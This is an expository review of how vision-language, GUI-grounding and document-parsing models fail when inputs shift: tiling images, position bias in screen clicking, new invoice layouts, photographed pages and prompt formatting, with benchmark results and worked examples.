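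Splitting an image into tiles avoids much of the shrinking. On 601 questions about small objects in large photographs, sending each photograph as an overview plus up to nine overlapping tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 50.7% to 83.7% because the service no longer rejected the photographs. A two-step method, in which the model names the relevant region and then receives it at full resolution, was at least as accurate as tiling on Gemini and came within 2.5 points of it on Claude. It used about 40% as many image tokens as tiling.

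Without such help, users may not notice that a detail is missing. When shrinking an image had removed the detail a question asked about, about half the time Claude and Gemini each answered that they could not tell. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of these cases, and Claude in 5% to 9%.

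## Layout on screens and in games: position learned as a cue

Moving a button to another part of the screen removes no detail, so a model that can no longer find the button has failed to transfer what it learned. One likely reason is that the model learned where the button usually is and relatively little about what it looks like or does.

Suppose a model learns to find the "Submit" button on pages that each have 20 things to click. On 95% of the training pages the button is at the top right, and on the rest it is equally likely to be in any of the other 19 places. The usual training penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the right answer. A model that gives each place a probability of 1/20 has a penalty of ln 20, or 3.00. A model that uses only how often the button appears in each place, and nothing from the page itself, has an average penalty of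 0.35, which is 88% lower. If the button were at the top right on every page, the model could reduce the penalty to zero without learning what the button does.

Suppose a redesign moves "Submit" to the bottom left and puts a similar "Cancel" button at the top right. In training, the top right was 361 times as likely as the bottom left to contain "Submit" (0.95 against 0.05/19). A model that correctly weighed these odds against appearance would click "Cancel" unless appearance favoured "Submit" by more than 361 to 1. Tests on pages with the old layout would not reveal this problem, because location and appearance both indicate the same button there.

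### Breakout with a raised paddle

An early demonstration used Breakout, a video game in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into bricks. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained agents on the standard game with A3C, a method that learns by trial and error which action to take for a given screen. They then tested the agents, without further training, on changed layouts, including one with the paddle a few pixels higher and another with a wall in the middle of the screen.

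| Agent | Standard game | Raised paddle | Middle wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, image only | not reported | 0.60 | 9.55 |
| A3C, image plus object labels | not reported | 11.10 | 8.00 |
| Schema Network | 36.33 | 41.42 | 35.22 |

The Schema Network, the team's own system, receives a list of objects instead of an image. It learns local rules of cause and effect, such as what happens when the ball hits a brick, and uses them to plan its moves. A rule about the ball touching the paddle works at any height. A3C learns to map screens directly to actions, and its training had included no screens with the paddle in the new place.

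A3C plays the altered games badly, but without its score on the standard game, we can't tell how much skill it lost. Its scores also had a spread of about 20 points around the average of 0.60. The wall blocks some shots and so changes which moves are best, which means it isn't a pure input shift. The raised paddle is closer to one, because the player should still move it under the ball.

Another test suggests that agents can fail on a new layout for reasons other than relying on position. Kansky and colleagues trained agents on a version of the game in which hitting bricks of two colours lost a point. These bricks were scattered at random, so agents could not use location to identify them. The researchers then put all the harmful bricks on one half of the screen. A3C did not aim for the harmless half more often than the other, and averaged 1.55 points at best, against 5.77 for the Schema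 Network.

### Clicking on zoomed and restyled pages

Computer-use models have a similar problem with software, because the layout changes whenever someone resizes a window or a company redesigns its website. The models receive a screenshot and an instruction and must produce the coordinates of a click, a task researchers call grounding.

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) took 390 steps from archived websites and rendered each page in four ways: unchanged, at 70% zoom, with a new visual style and shuffled buttons, and with smaller text. They tested three 7-billion-parameter models from one lineage. UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL with extra training on screenshots and computer tasks, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 with further training that rewards correct clicks. Each page had one instruction that named the target and another that described its position, such as "click the button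 above 'Email'". Each model answered both instructions with and without writing out its reasoning first.

Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 percentage points, depending on the model and the type of instruction. For example, UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 84.9% when the instruction named the target. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models associate elements with absolute positions. If the page shrinks towards its top left corner, a button 1,000 pixels from the left edge moves to 700. Some clicks landed on whatever now occupied the target's old position.

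However, Wang and colleagues describe such clicks without counting them, so it is unclear how much of the loss these clicks explain. Zooming out also shrinks everything on the page, which can cause errors by itself. A button of 100 by 30 pixels becomes 70 by 21, so a click that used to land just inside its edge now misses. Illegible text is a less likely explanation because smaller text alone had no significant effect, though that test shrank letters by at most 20%.

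Restyling changed average accuracy by less than 3 points for every model and type of instruction, but many individual clicks went from right to wrong or wrong to right. This happened to 9% to 11% of clicks when the instruction named the target and 19% to 22% when it described the target's location.

This happened because gains and losses nearly cancelled. Three models, two types of instruction and two reasoning modes make 12 combinations. With 390 steps each, they give 4,680 pairs of clicks to compare for each change.

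| Change to the page | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Flip rate | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 |
| New style, shuffled buttons | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 |

The flip rate adds the clicks that went from right to wrong to those that went from wrong to right, while the net loss subtracts the second group from the first. For restyling, the flip rate is (378 + 320)/4,680, or 14.9%, and the net loss is (378 − 320)/4,680, or 1.2%. Zooming and restyling changed the outcome of about the same number of clicks, but zooming's changes were much more often for the worse. A company that uses a model to fill in one form would care about the flip rate, because a redesign that breaks that form doesn't help the company by fixing someone else's.

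The near-balance is also some evidence that the models didn't rely strongly on position. If they had mostly clicked where buttons usually are, shuffling the buttons should have broken many more clicks than it fixed. But Wang and colleagues don't report how far the shuffling moved the targets, and if most stayed near their old places, the test was weak.

The redesign may not have caused all of the flips. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, point out that an agent can complete a task once and then fail at the same task with nothing changed. They studied long tasks rather than single clicks, but *GUI-Perturbed* reports no repeat runs on unchanged pages, so we can't tell how many flips would have happened without the redesign.

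### "Left of" and "right of"

The largest drop in *GUI-Perturbed*, 27 to 56 points, came from changing the instruction. UI-TARS-1.5 found 91.0% of targets when the instruction named them but only 35.0% when it described their location. GTA1 had the smallest drop, from 92.8% to 65.8%. These figures show that the models are bad at following spatial descriptions. The pages stayed the same, so the figures don't measure how the models cope with a new layout.

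Spatial instructions can reveal a model's bias towards one part of the screen. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) uses pairs of instructions that share a screenshot and a landmark, but one asks for the element to the landmark's left and the other for the element to its right. A model that always clicked the same spot would answer at most one of the two correctly. Fifteen of 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, did better on "left of" than on "right of", and the average gap across all 19 was 17 points. Jahin and Parvez hypothesise that the models learned this bias from Western software, which tends to put common controls on the left.

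This claim needs more support, because Wang and colleagues found the opposite, with higher accuracy on "right" than on "left". The direction of the preference seems to depend on the models or the test pages. Most of the errors in *GUI-Primitives* also had little to do with left and right, since 60% to 92% of clicks for each type of spatial relation missed both candidates.

### One icon in 1,600 places

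In *ScreenHaystack*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of position more cleanly by moving one target around and leaving everything else unchanged. They pasted an icon onto ten large screenshots at each position of a 40 by 40 grid and asked models to click it. Three kinds of icon gave 30 trials per position and 48,000 in all.

All five models tested had "blind zones", areas of the screen where accuracy was unusually low. Qwen3-VL-32B had a weak band near the middle. Its accuracy was below 80% in 46% of positions and averaged 19% in those positions. The smaller Qwen3-VL-8B fell below 80% in only 8% of positions, so a larger model is not necessarily more consistent across the screen.

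The team tested whether this mattered for real targets on ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of high-resolution screenshots of professional software. They marked the worst fifth of positions for each model. Accuracy was 7.1 to 16.1 points lower on real targets in those positions, but those targets may have been harder for other reasons, such as being smaller. The team therefore shifted whole screenshots so that targets crossed into or out of a blind zone, and whatever ran off one edge reappeared at the opposite one.

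Moving targets into a blind zone lowered accuracy by 17.6 points on average, and moving them out raised it by 8.1. Shifts that didn't cross the boundary changed average accuracy by less than a point, so cutting up the screenshots does not explain these changes. GTA1 and UI-TARS-1.5, which Wang and colleagues also tested, lost about 30 points each when targets moved into their blind zones. This is much stronger evidence than the zoom test gave that position itself affects whether a model finds its target.

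Uneven training data could produce such zones. Menus and toolbars occupy some parts of the screen far more often than others, and a model that has learned where targets usually are will give little probability to other places. Li and colleagues tested this by training models on artificial examples with some positions missing. On a test that covered the whole screen, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.4% when the missing positions were defined by horizontal position alone, 95.3% when they were defined by vertical position alone, and 77.4% when they formed a region defined by both. The model could apparently use what it had learned elsewhere to fill a gap along one axis, but not a gap defined by both.

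That shows that gaps in training can cause blind zones, but it can't confirm that they caused the ones in the public models, because developers keep much of the training data private. The models' position encodings may also contribute.

### A 28-pixel border

Even a tiny shift in a screenshot can change where a model clicks. In *MVP*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) ran GTA1 on the ScreenSpot-Pro screenshots twice, once unchanged and once with a 28-pixel border, which is less than 1% of the width of a 3,840-pixel-wide screen. The predicted click moved by 193 pixels on average, much more than the size of a typical target. This average may combine many small movements with a few huge jumps. The clicks moved most on high-resolution screens and with small targets.

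GTA1 processes images in blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, so a border on the left or top would move the page by almost exactly one token. Each block would then contain nearly the same pixels as before, in a new position. This suggests that the change in position caused the trouble, though Zhang and colleagues did not separate it from the border's other effects.

The model was right on 49.8% of the original screenshots. Adding the border turned 7.3% of all answers from right to wrong and 7.8% from wrong to right, so overall accuracy barely changed. The model was right both times on about 42.5% of the screenshots and at least once on about 57.5%.

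Zhang and colleagues take the difference between 49.8% and 57.5% as a sign that the model can find more targets than a single attempt shows. This has some merit, because a random click would almost never hit a tiny button. But the better of two attempts always scores at least as well as one, and picking it requires already knowing the answer. A model that chose at random between two similar buttons would score 50% on one attempt and 75% if either of two attempts counted, despite having no way to identify the right button.

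A method is more convincing if it can choose among the attempts without knowing the answer. Zhang and colleagues built such a method, and it needs no training. It uses the model's attention to select four promising regions of the screenshot, crops and enlarges them, and has the model predict a click in each region and in the full image. It then groups clicks that lie within 14 pixels of a common centre and returns the centre of the largest group. Correct clicks should fall close together because they all lie inside the same button, while many wrong ones scatter.

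| Method, using GTA1 on ScreenSpot-Pro | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One full screenshot | 49.8 |
| Views made by adding borders, largest group | 57.3 |
| Cropped views, average of all clicks | 46.6 |
| Cropped views, one click at random | 55.7 |
| Cropped views without enlargement, largest group | 59.1 |
| Cropped and enlarged views, largest group | 61.7 |

Averaging the clicks is worse than using a single screenshot. If two clicks land on the right button at (100, 100) and a third lands on the wrong one at (900, 500), the average is (367, 233), which may be empty space. Choosing the largest group of clicks instead would give (100, 100).

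The bordered views are the best evidence about stability because they add no detail and magnify nothing. They raised accuracy by 7.5 points, so the model had usable knowledge that it often failed to apply in a single attempt. Cropping and enlarging added another 4.4 points, but that gain may come from making small targets easier to see.

The method cannot correct a mistake that the model makes in every view. More than four views brought no consistent improvement, because the clicks tended to gather at a few fixed places. The method also requires five predictions for every click. On OSWorld-G, whose screenshots have lower resolution, the gains were only 0.3 to 4.9 points, which fits the idea that large screens cause most of the instability.

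### Training on varied pages

Wang and colleagues varied position in training to keep UI-TARS-1.5 from relying on it as a cue, but this didn't help. They used up to 25,000 examples from restyled, zoomed and otherwise altered pages. Before the extra training, zooming out lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 points on instructions that named the target. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 5.9 points, depending on the training set. The longest run on the largest set also lowered average accuracy on unchanged pages from 63.3% to 61.4%. Training on real screenshots from other collections worked no better than training on the altered pages, which suggests that the training method was at fault.

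The team used a very light training method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices. Here, those matrices had 0.042% as many parameters as the whole model. The team tested only one adapter size and one model, and they say the result doesn't rule out success with other kinds of training.

The *ScreenHaystack* experiments were more successful. Li and colleagues cropped and padded training screenshots so that more targets fell in Qwen3-VL-8B's blind zones. This raised accuracy from 77.4% to 94.1% in the artificial test with a region missing. On real software the benefit was small, and most of the improvement came from the additional training itself. Ordinary training on the Click-100k collection raised the model's ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy from 50.3% to 59.5%. Accuracy reached 60.4% when targets were moved at random and 61.5% when they were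 moved toward the blind zones.

### Whole tasks and newer agents

Errors in single clicks matter more when a task takes many clicks. If each click succeeds 95% of the time and the agent never recovers from a mistake, it completes a ten-click task about 60% of the time. At 90% per click, it completes only about 35%. Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so researchers also need to test them on whole tasks.

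In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop in six versions each, most of them modelled on different eras of web design, while keeping the tasks and information the same. Agents that worked from screenshots were vulnerable to the changes, and agents that read the page's underlying text became brittle after training on a single version. Training on several versions, with demonstrations from a stronger agent, raised the success rate of the small model Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7%. The demonstrations also taught it to plan and keep notes, so the variety of versions probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Some of the older sites also require different steps for the same task, so the agents faced more than a change in input.

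In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) changed the colours, fonts and text of simple apps, but not the positions of their buttons, and ran more than 10,000 trials. Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 20% to 75% across versions. Repeated runs on the same version provide a baseline for random variation, which *GUI-Perturbed* lacks. For several agents, success varied more than twice as much across versions as within one, so randomness can't account for all of the variation.

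The most recent agents in these tests ran on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since overtaken. In *RealGUINoise*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents everyday web and phone tasks with and without 42 kinds of disturbance. They counted a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded, which reduces the effect of a single unlucky run. The disturbances lowered all seven agents' completion rates, by between 13.8% and 78.6% of the original level. They included larger text and a rotated phone screen, but also pop-ups, delays and misleading labels. Each attempt was also limited to ten steps, so an agent could fail because it had spent too many of them closing pop-ups.

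## Document recognition: new templates, scans and photographs

Document-processing software has to cope with changes in layout and recording device, often at the same time. For example, a supplier might redesign its invoice, and the customer might send in a phone photograph of it instead of a scan. The new layout keeps all the information, but the photograph may be too blurred for anyone to read.

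### Two ways to read an invoice

A pipeline takes four steps to process the letter-size invoice described earlier, which a clerk scanned at 200 dots per inch. A layout detector first draws a rectangle around each block, such as an address, a table or the total. A text recogniser then turns the pixels in each rectangle into characters (optical character recognition, or OCR). Next, the software puts the blocks in reading order. Finally, an extractor picks out the fields the company needs.

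In the end-to-end design, a vision-language model takes in the whole page and outputs the text and tables one token at a time. There are no separate steps, but the model still has to locate each block and put the blocks in the right order.

If a supplier moves the total from the bottom of the page to the top, a pipeline may still read every character correctly, but its extractor could return whatever number is now at the bottom if it learned to use position as a cue. An end-to-end model can make the same mistake or skip the unfamiliar block.

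Suppose the new design puts the billing and delivery addresses side by side. If the detector draws one rectangle around both, the recogniser may read straight across and produce "12 High Street 4 Dock Road". If it draws two, the ordering step has to place all of the left address before the right one. An end-to-end model can also read across the gap, or transcribe the left address and omit the right one.

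A curved page makes it hard to isolate a line of text in a rectangle. Lines of 12-point text are about 33 pixels apart at this resolution. If the paper bends so that the middle of a line sags by 70 pixels, a rectangle that holds the whole line must be about 100 pixels tall, so it also contains pieces of neighbouring lines. An end-to-end model doesn't use these rectangles, but the letters are still tilted and stretched, and with 14-pixel patches the line drifts down through five rows of patches and back up.

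### Words with coordinates

Many extractors are language models that receive each word and its place on the page. LayoutLM, an influential example from 2020, learns encodings for two-dimensional positions, as *VILA* (2021) explains. The OCR software supplies a box (x₀, y₀, x₁, y₁) for each word, and the model adds encodings for these coordinates to the word's own encoding.

LayoutLM rescales the coordinates of each word on the page to run from 0 to 1,000. If an invoice scan is 1,700 pixels wide and 2,200 high, and the total starts at column 1,200 and row 1,800, its box starts at (706, 818). Scanning the same page at a lower resolution, such as 100 dots per inch, leaves these numbers unchanged, which protects the model from that kind of input shift. But if the supplier moves the total to row 200, the second number drops to 91, and a model that learned to expect totals near 818 may miss it.

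*Do-GOOD* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested how much such models depend on each kind of input. One task was to label the text on scanned forms as headers, questions, answers or other text. Performance was measured by F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the true items it finds, and has a maximum of 100. LayoutLMv3, a later version that also receives the page image, scored 90.29. Hiding the image lowered its score only to 90.18, but hiding the coordinates lowered it to 29.87. The trained model therefore relied heavily on coordinates, though a model trained without them might have learned to make better use of the words.

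Coordinates did not matter for every task. When LayoutLMv3 answered questions about documents, hiding them left its score at 78.76.

He and colleagues then changed the image, the text and the layout separately. They replaced page backgrounds with photographs, introduced spelling errors like those of a poor text recogniser, and merged or moved boxes. They also labelled 50 real forms that they had chosen for being unlike the training forms. Five models gave these F1 scores:

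| Model | Original forms | Some text moved | New real forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLM | 82.82 | 54.64 | 47.94 |
| LayoutLMv2 | 89.91 | 81.33 | 62.39 |
| LayoutLMv3 | 90.29 | 84.95 | 57.88 |
| BROS | 88.98 | 84.37 | 60.20 |
| LiLT | 88.25 | 68.83 | 57.45 |

LayoutLMv3 lost only about 5 points when the team moved text, but the test was easy because they chose pieces that the model had already tended to label correctly when their positions were shuffled. The model still mislabelled every header, compared with 4% of questions and answers, so it probably recognised headers mainly by their position.

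The 32 points the model lost on the new forms are closer to what a company would see with a new supplier. But those forms also differed in wording and appearance, so the loss can't all be attributed to layout.

### New collections and new publishers

Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, tested whether models that sort documents by type work on a new collection. The standard training set, RVL-CDIP, contains 320,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, all from lawsuits against tobacco companies and none later than 2006. The team collected 1,002 documents of the same types from other sources, most of which had never been on paper.

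The accuracy of DiT, which uses only the image, fell from 93.3% to 78.6%. The accuracy of LayoutLMv2, which also receives the words and their bounding boxes, fell from 88.7% to 55.6%. DiT recognised 49 of the 57 invoices in the new collection, while LayoutLMv2 recognised 19.

The models received pages shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. At that size 12-point text is about three pixels tall, so a model that received only the image must have relied mostly on the general look of the page, which changes with fashion and industry. LayoutLMv2 also received the words but still did worst. Its OCR software may be part of the reason, since the model's accuracy on the old collection was also well below the 95.3% that its developers had reported with a different OCR system.

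One possible explanation was that the models had adapted to the specks and smudges of old scanners. To test this, Larson and colleagues added artificial scanner noise to the new documents. LayoutLMv2's score barely changed, at 56.3%, and DiT's dropped to 70.6%. The absence of noise therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause, unless the artificial noise was a poor imitation.

The models' confidence scores weren't much help either. Larson and colleagues also collected documents that fit none of the 16 categories, such as sheet music, and checked whether the models were less confident about them. DiT's AUC for separating these from documents that did fit a category was 0.894 when the latter came from the old collection, but 0.728 when they came from the new one. A company that sent low-confidence documents to a clerk would therefore send many ordinary invoices from new suppliers and still miss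 some documents that fit no category.

Documents from different collections can differ in subject matter and period as well as layout. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Layout-Infused Language Models Robust to Layout Distribution Shifts?*, kept the type of document fixed by using only biomedical papers. The models had to label each word as part of the title and authors, the body text, a page number or one of nine other categories. The team trained them on about 2,000 papers from three publishers and tested them on papers from a fourth, using four different test publishers in turn. For comparison, they also trained models on papers from the test publisher.

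| Model | Input | F1, same publisher | F1, new publisher | F1, new publisher after ten labelled papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | text | 93.81 | 74.52 | 89.64 |
| SciBERT | text | 94.24 | 78.86 | 90.50 |
| LayoutLM | text, boxes | 94.33 | 74.11 | 90.14 |
| LayoutLMv2 | text, boxes, image | 94.28 | 74.65 | 90.95 |
| LayoutLMv3 | text, boxes, image | 94.58 | 76.50 | 90.28 |

SciBERT did better on new publishers than every model with layout inputs, and Chen and colleagues conclude that those models overfit to familiar layouts. But SciBERT also had an advantage unrelated to layout, because it had first learned from a large body of scientific text. BERT is the fairer comparison, since LayoutLM is BERT with bounding boxes added. On new publishers, BERT lost 19.3 points and LayoutLM lost 20.2, a difference well within the variation between training runs. The boxes did not protect against new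 layouts, but there is little evidence that they did much harm.

The text-only models probably failed for similar reasons. They received the words in page order, with markers between blocks of text, so they had some information about layout too.

The scores for individual categories are better evidence that layout was responsible. F1 fell by 51.9 points for page numbers, which a model can hardly recognise except by position, but by only 9.2 points for body text. If unfamiliar vocabulary had been the main problem, F1 for body text would probably have fallen more.

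After training on just ten labelled papers from the new publisher, the models recovered about 80% of the loss and scored 3.3 to 4.3 points below their original results. Spreading the same number of original training papers over 25 publishers instead of three raised F1 on a new publisher by 9.9 points, but spreading them over 125 added only another 0.3.

### Unfamiliar pages in 2026

End-to-end models have the same weakness. In *Structured Layout Priors for Robust Out-of-Distribution Visual Document Understanding*, El Hachem, Nassar and colleagues (2026) tested granite-docling, a small model (258 million parameters), on about 10,000 pages whose structure differed from anything in its training data. The F1 score for its text output, out of 1, was 0.84 on familiar kinds of pages and 0.37 on the new ones.

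The errors were almost all omissions. About 94% of the text the model wrote was right, but it wrote only 26% of what was on the pages. El Hachem and colleagues attribute this to a failure in the first of two steps, where the model has to find each block and decide whether it is a heading, a table or something else before writing it out. If this step fails, the model may skip the block, produce broken markup or repeat the same text endlessly.

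To test this, they had a separate detector find the blocks and added a list of their types and coordinates to the model's prompt. After further training with such lists, the model scored 0.92 on the new pages, higher than its 0.85 on the familiar ones. So the new pages weren't unusually hard to read, and nearly all of the original model's drop in score was a failure to transfer. It is less clear how well this method would work elsewhere, since the test set is private and the detector's own training data may have included similar pages.

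The remedy is a compromise between the two designs. A pipeline that sends only cropped blocks to the recogniser loses any block the detector misses, but this model still receives the whole page. Its F1 hardly changed when El Hachem and colleagues left out some of the detected blocks in tests on familiar pages.

Larger and newer systems also do much worse on some new collections. *TeleOCR* (Cai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the five best systems, including TeleOCR itself, scored between 95.2 and 96.9 out of 100 on OmniDocBench, a standard set of digital pages. This overall score averages the accuracy of the text, formulas and tables. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) reports that the same five systems, scored in the same way, got between 64.5 and 87.2 on PureDocBench, a set of newly generated pages.

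Those pages were clean, so scanning and photography did not cause the lower scores. The pages may simply contain harder tables and formulas, which would lower any system's scores. But PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 was half a point behind TeleOCR on OmniDocBench and 22.7 points behind on the new pages. Similar scores on a familiar benchmark are evidently of little use for predicting which system will cope better with a new supplier's invoices.

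### Photographs and flattening

*DocPTBench* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of the same documents: digital originals, photographs, and photographs that a commercial tool had flattened. It measured errors by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the output into the correct text, usually given as a percentage of the text's length.

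If a page contains the 12-character text "Total 420.00" and the model outputs "Tota1 42.00", correcting the output takes two edits, replacing the 1 with an l and inserting a 0. The edit distance is 2/12, or 16.7%. If the model outputs "Total 920.00", the distance is only 8.3%, but a clerk who trusts it will pay 500 too much.

The same method works for reading order, with blocks in place of characters. If the correct order is A, B, C, D and the model outputs A, C, B, D, correcting it takes two replacements, so the error is 50%.

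The overall error is the average for text, formulas, tables and reading order. These are the results for documents in English:

| Model | Digital original (%) | Photographed (%) | Flattened (%) | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5 | 37.5 | 15.9 | 80% |
| dots.ocr | 12.5 | 33.7 | 16.3 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 13.4 | 54.4 | 22.1 | 79% |
| MonkeyOCR | 14.6 | 46.4 | 18.8 | 87% |
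| olmOCR2 | 16.1 | 27.8 | 17.5 | 88% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.6 | 27.7 | 19.0 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.8 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 38% |

Flattening cannot restore words that the photograph failed to capture, so the errors it removed must have come from text that was in the photograph but that the model couldn't use while the page was bent or tilted. These errors account for 17.4 of the 21.2 points dots.ocr lost. The other 3.8 could come from blur, poor lighting or mistakes by the flattening tool. On Chinese documents, dots.ocr recovered less, about 62% of its loss.

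The change in geometry may not account for all of the gain, because the tool's web address describes it as cropping and enhancing images. If the tool also evened out the lighting or sharpened the letters, some of the gain came from that. The conclusion that most of the needed information had survived would still hold.

Of the 1,381 "photographs", 981 were digital originals distorted by software, and 400 were real photographs of 100 documents under four conditions. Software distortion may well remove less detail than a phone camera in a dim office does, so flattening could recover a smaller share of the loss in real photographs.

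Du and colleagues attribute the heavy losses of specialised document models to pipelines that assume rectangular blocks. That fits MonkeyOCR and PaddleOCR-VL, but the largest loss in the table, 41 points, belongs to DeepSeek-OCR, an end-to-end model. It recovered most of that loss after flattening, so curved pages can evidently cause large losses even without such a pipeline.

Although TeleOCR is a pipeline, it handles curved pages without a separate flattening tool. It outlines each block with a series of points that can follow a bend in the paper. Cai and colleagues trained it on artificially distorted pages paired with the correct outlines, then tested it on Wild-OmniDocBench. According to *Towards Real-World Document Parsing via Realistic Scene Synthesis and Document-Aware Training* (2026), the makers of this set printed the OmniDocBench pages, folded or crumpled them, and photographed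 them under varied lighting. They also photographed pages on screens, which adds ripple patterns and reflections.

TeleOCR scored 88.5, the best of the nine systems that Cai and colleagues compared. Three of the four end-to-end models scored lower than all five pipelines, which offers little support for the team's claim that end-to-end models are generally more robust to bent pages. Newer pipelines may have caught up, since PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 also replaced simple rectangles with outlines of several points.

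A model's score on photographed pages depends a great deal on how the photographs were taken, so a claim that it "works on photographs" means little without a description of them. *Real5-OmniDocBench* (2026) also recaptures OmniDocBench pages, under five conditions including scanning, warping and uneven lighting. In the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026), the same system scores 95.2 on Real5-OmniDocBench and 87.9 on Wild-OmniDocBench.

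### Simulated and real damage

Simulated damage is easy to produce, and PureDocBench lets researchers check directly whether it predicts how a model handles real photographs. Each of its 1,475 pages comes in three versions with the same content. The clean version is a direct rendering. For the digital version, software imitates damage such as ageing, photocopying, compression and bad lighting. The real version is a phone photograph of a print or photocopy, a photograph of a screen, or a screenshot that has passed through social media.

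Across 58 models, the average score fell by 3.34 points on the digital version and 11.61 on the real one. The digital simulation was therefore much too mild. The makers counted 83 pages in the real version that were very hard for people to read. Even if every model had scored zero on these pages, they would account for only about 4 of the 11.6 points, assuming each page counts equally.

A mild simulation could still be useful if the models whose performance dropped most on it also dropped most on real images. They tended to, with a correlation of about 0.6 between the two drops, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 would be none. But an individual model's drop on the simulation can be a very misleading guide to its drop on real images.

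| Model | Type | Clean | Digital | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeleOCR | pipeline | 87.16 | 79.40 | 69.08 |
| GLM-OCR | pipeline | 68.65 | 63.06 | 58.31 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | end-to-end | 79.59 | 77.99 | 69.14 |
| dots.ocr | end-to-end | 72.01 | 65.95 | 55.68 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | general | 66.37 | 65.81 | 54.09 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | general | 79.97 | 79.11 | 75.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 70.04 | 69.28 | 71.98 |

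Qwen3-VL-2B lost only 0.6 points to simulated damage, while GLM-OCR lost 5.6. On real images, Qwen3-VL-2B lost more than GLM-OCR (12.3 points versus 10.3), so a company that relied on the simulated results would have chosen the model that was less robust on real images.

TeleOCR ranked first on clean pages but eighth on real ones, behind six general-purpose models and WeVisDoc-4B. Its score fell by 18.1 points, more than most pipelines' scores did, although its training data included millions of artificially distorted pages. In their own run, Cai and colleagues measured 86.90, 77.47 and 70.85 for the three versions. The two sets of results differ by up to 1.9 points for the same model, so smaller gaps between models probably mean little.

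General-purpose models lost an average of 9.3 points on real images, compared with 13.0 for specialised end-to-end models and 14.2 for pipelines. Broader training data or model size could explain the smaller loss, but the comparison doesn't separate the two.

Reading clean pages better doesn't necessarily reduce a model's drop in score on real ones. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) introduces a model that scores about 8 points higher than its predecessor on all three versions, but it still loses 14.5 points between clean and real pages, compared with 14.7 for its predecessor.

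### Omissions and invented text

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* also gives examples of individual errors, many of which look like correct output. MinerU2.5-Pro left "Hazelnut" out of a list of three ingredients in a photograph of a creased menu, though it had copied the list correctly from the clean and digital versions. On a medical bill, HunyuanOCR dropped the cell containing the total of $3,845.00 and widened the neighbouring cell to fill the space.

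Wrong reading order can be just as hard to spot. If a model writes the delivery address under "Bill to", the output still has no misspelled or missing words.

When a traditional text recogniser can't identify a letter, it tends to produce something like "Sm%th", which a clerk or a spelling checker will notice. A vision-language model is trained to continue text plausibly, so it is more likely to write a real word. Suppose a crease has blurred the name "Smyth" on an invoice. The pixels favour "Smyth" over "Smith" by 3 to 1, but "Smith" was 100 times as common in the model's training text. A model that combines both kinds of evidence will rate "Smith" about 33 times as likely. Using word frequency in this way gives the right answer more often than not, but when it fails, the invoice goes to the wrong customer and nothing in the output looks odd.

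Misread digits are harder to notice than misread letters, since almost any digit looks plausible in almost any place. On a clean page, GLM-OCR misread a shipping total of USD 426,370.00 as USD 420,370.00. Such an error has little effect on edit distance. On a page of 2,000 characters, one wrong digit adds 0.05%, the same as a missing comma.

Comparing the output with something that should agree with it offers the best chance of catching these errors. The shipping document also gave the amount in words, which GLM-OCR copied correctly, so a program that compared the two amounts would have found the mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro read a hotel's revenue growth as 112% instead of +11% on a page with simulated uneven lighting. It read the other two versions of the page correctly, so comparing the result with that from a second image would have exposed the error.

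## Text prompts: the same question in another format

Adding a space to a question or capitalising a label leaves in everything a reader needs. If a language model scores lower after such a change, it may have failed to apply what it learned to the new format, or the scoring software may have marked correct answers as wrong. Scoring errors of this kind account for a good part of the most alarming results.

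### What a colon or a capital changes

Language models receive text as tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The example below shows one question in two formats. Slashes separate the tokens, dots stand for spaces, arrows stand for line breaks, and bold marks the tokens that differ. How the text is divided into tokens depends on the model.

Format 1: **Question** / **:** / ·Is / ·ice / ·lighter / ·than / ·water / ? / **↵** / **Answer** / **:**

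Format 2: **QUEST** / **ION** / **·-** / ·Is / ·ice / ·lighter / ·than / ·water / ? / **·;** / **·ANS** / **WER** / **·-**

The question's six tokens stay the same, but the number of tokens around them rises from five to seven. The question also starts one position later, so its position encodings change. A model stores a separate list of numbers for each token, and the list for "Answer" need not resemble those for "ANS" and "WER". The model has to learn from examples that the two forms mean the same thing.

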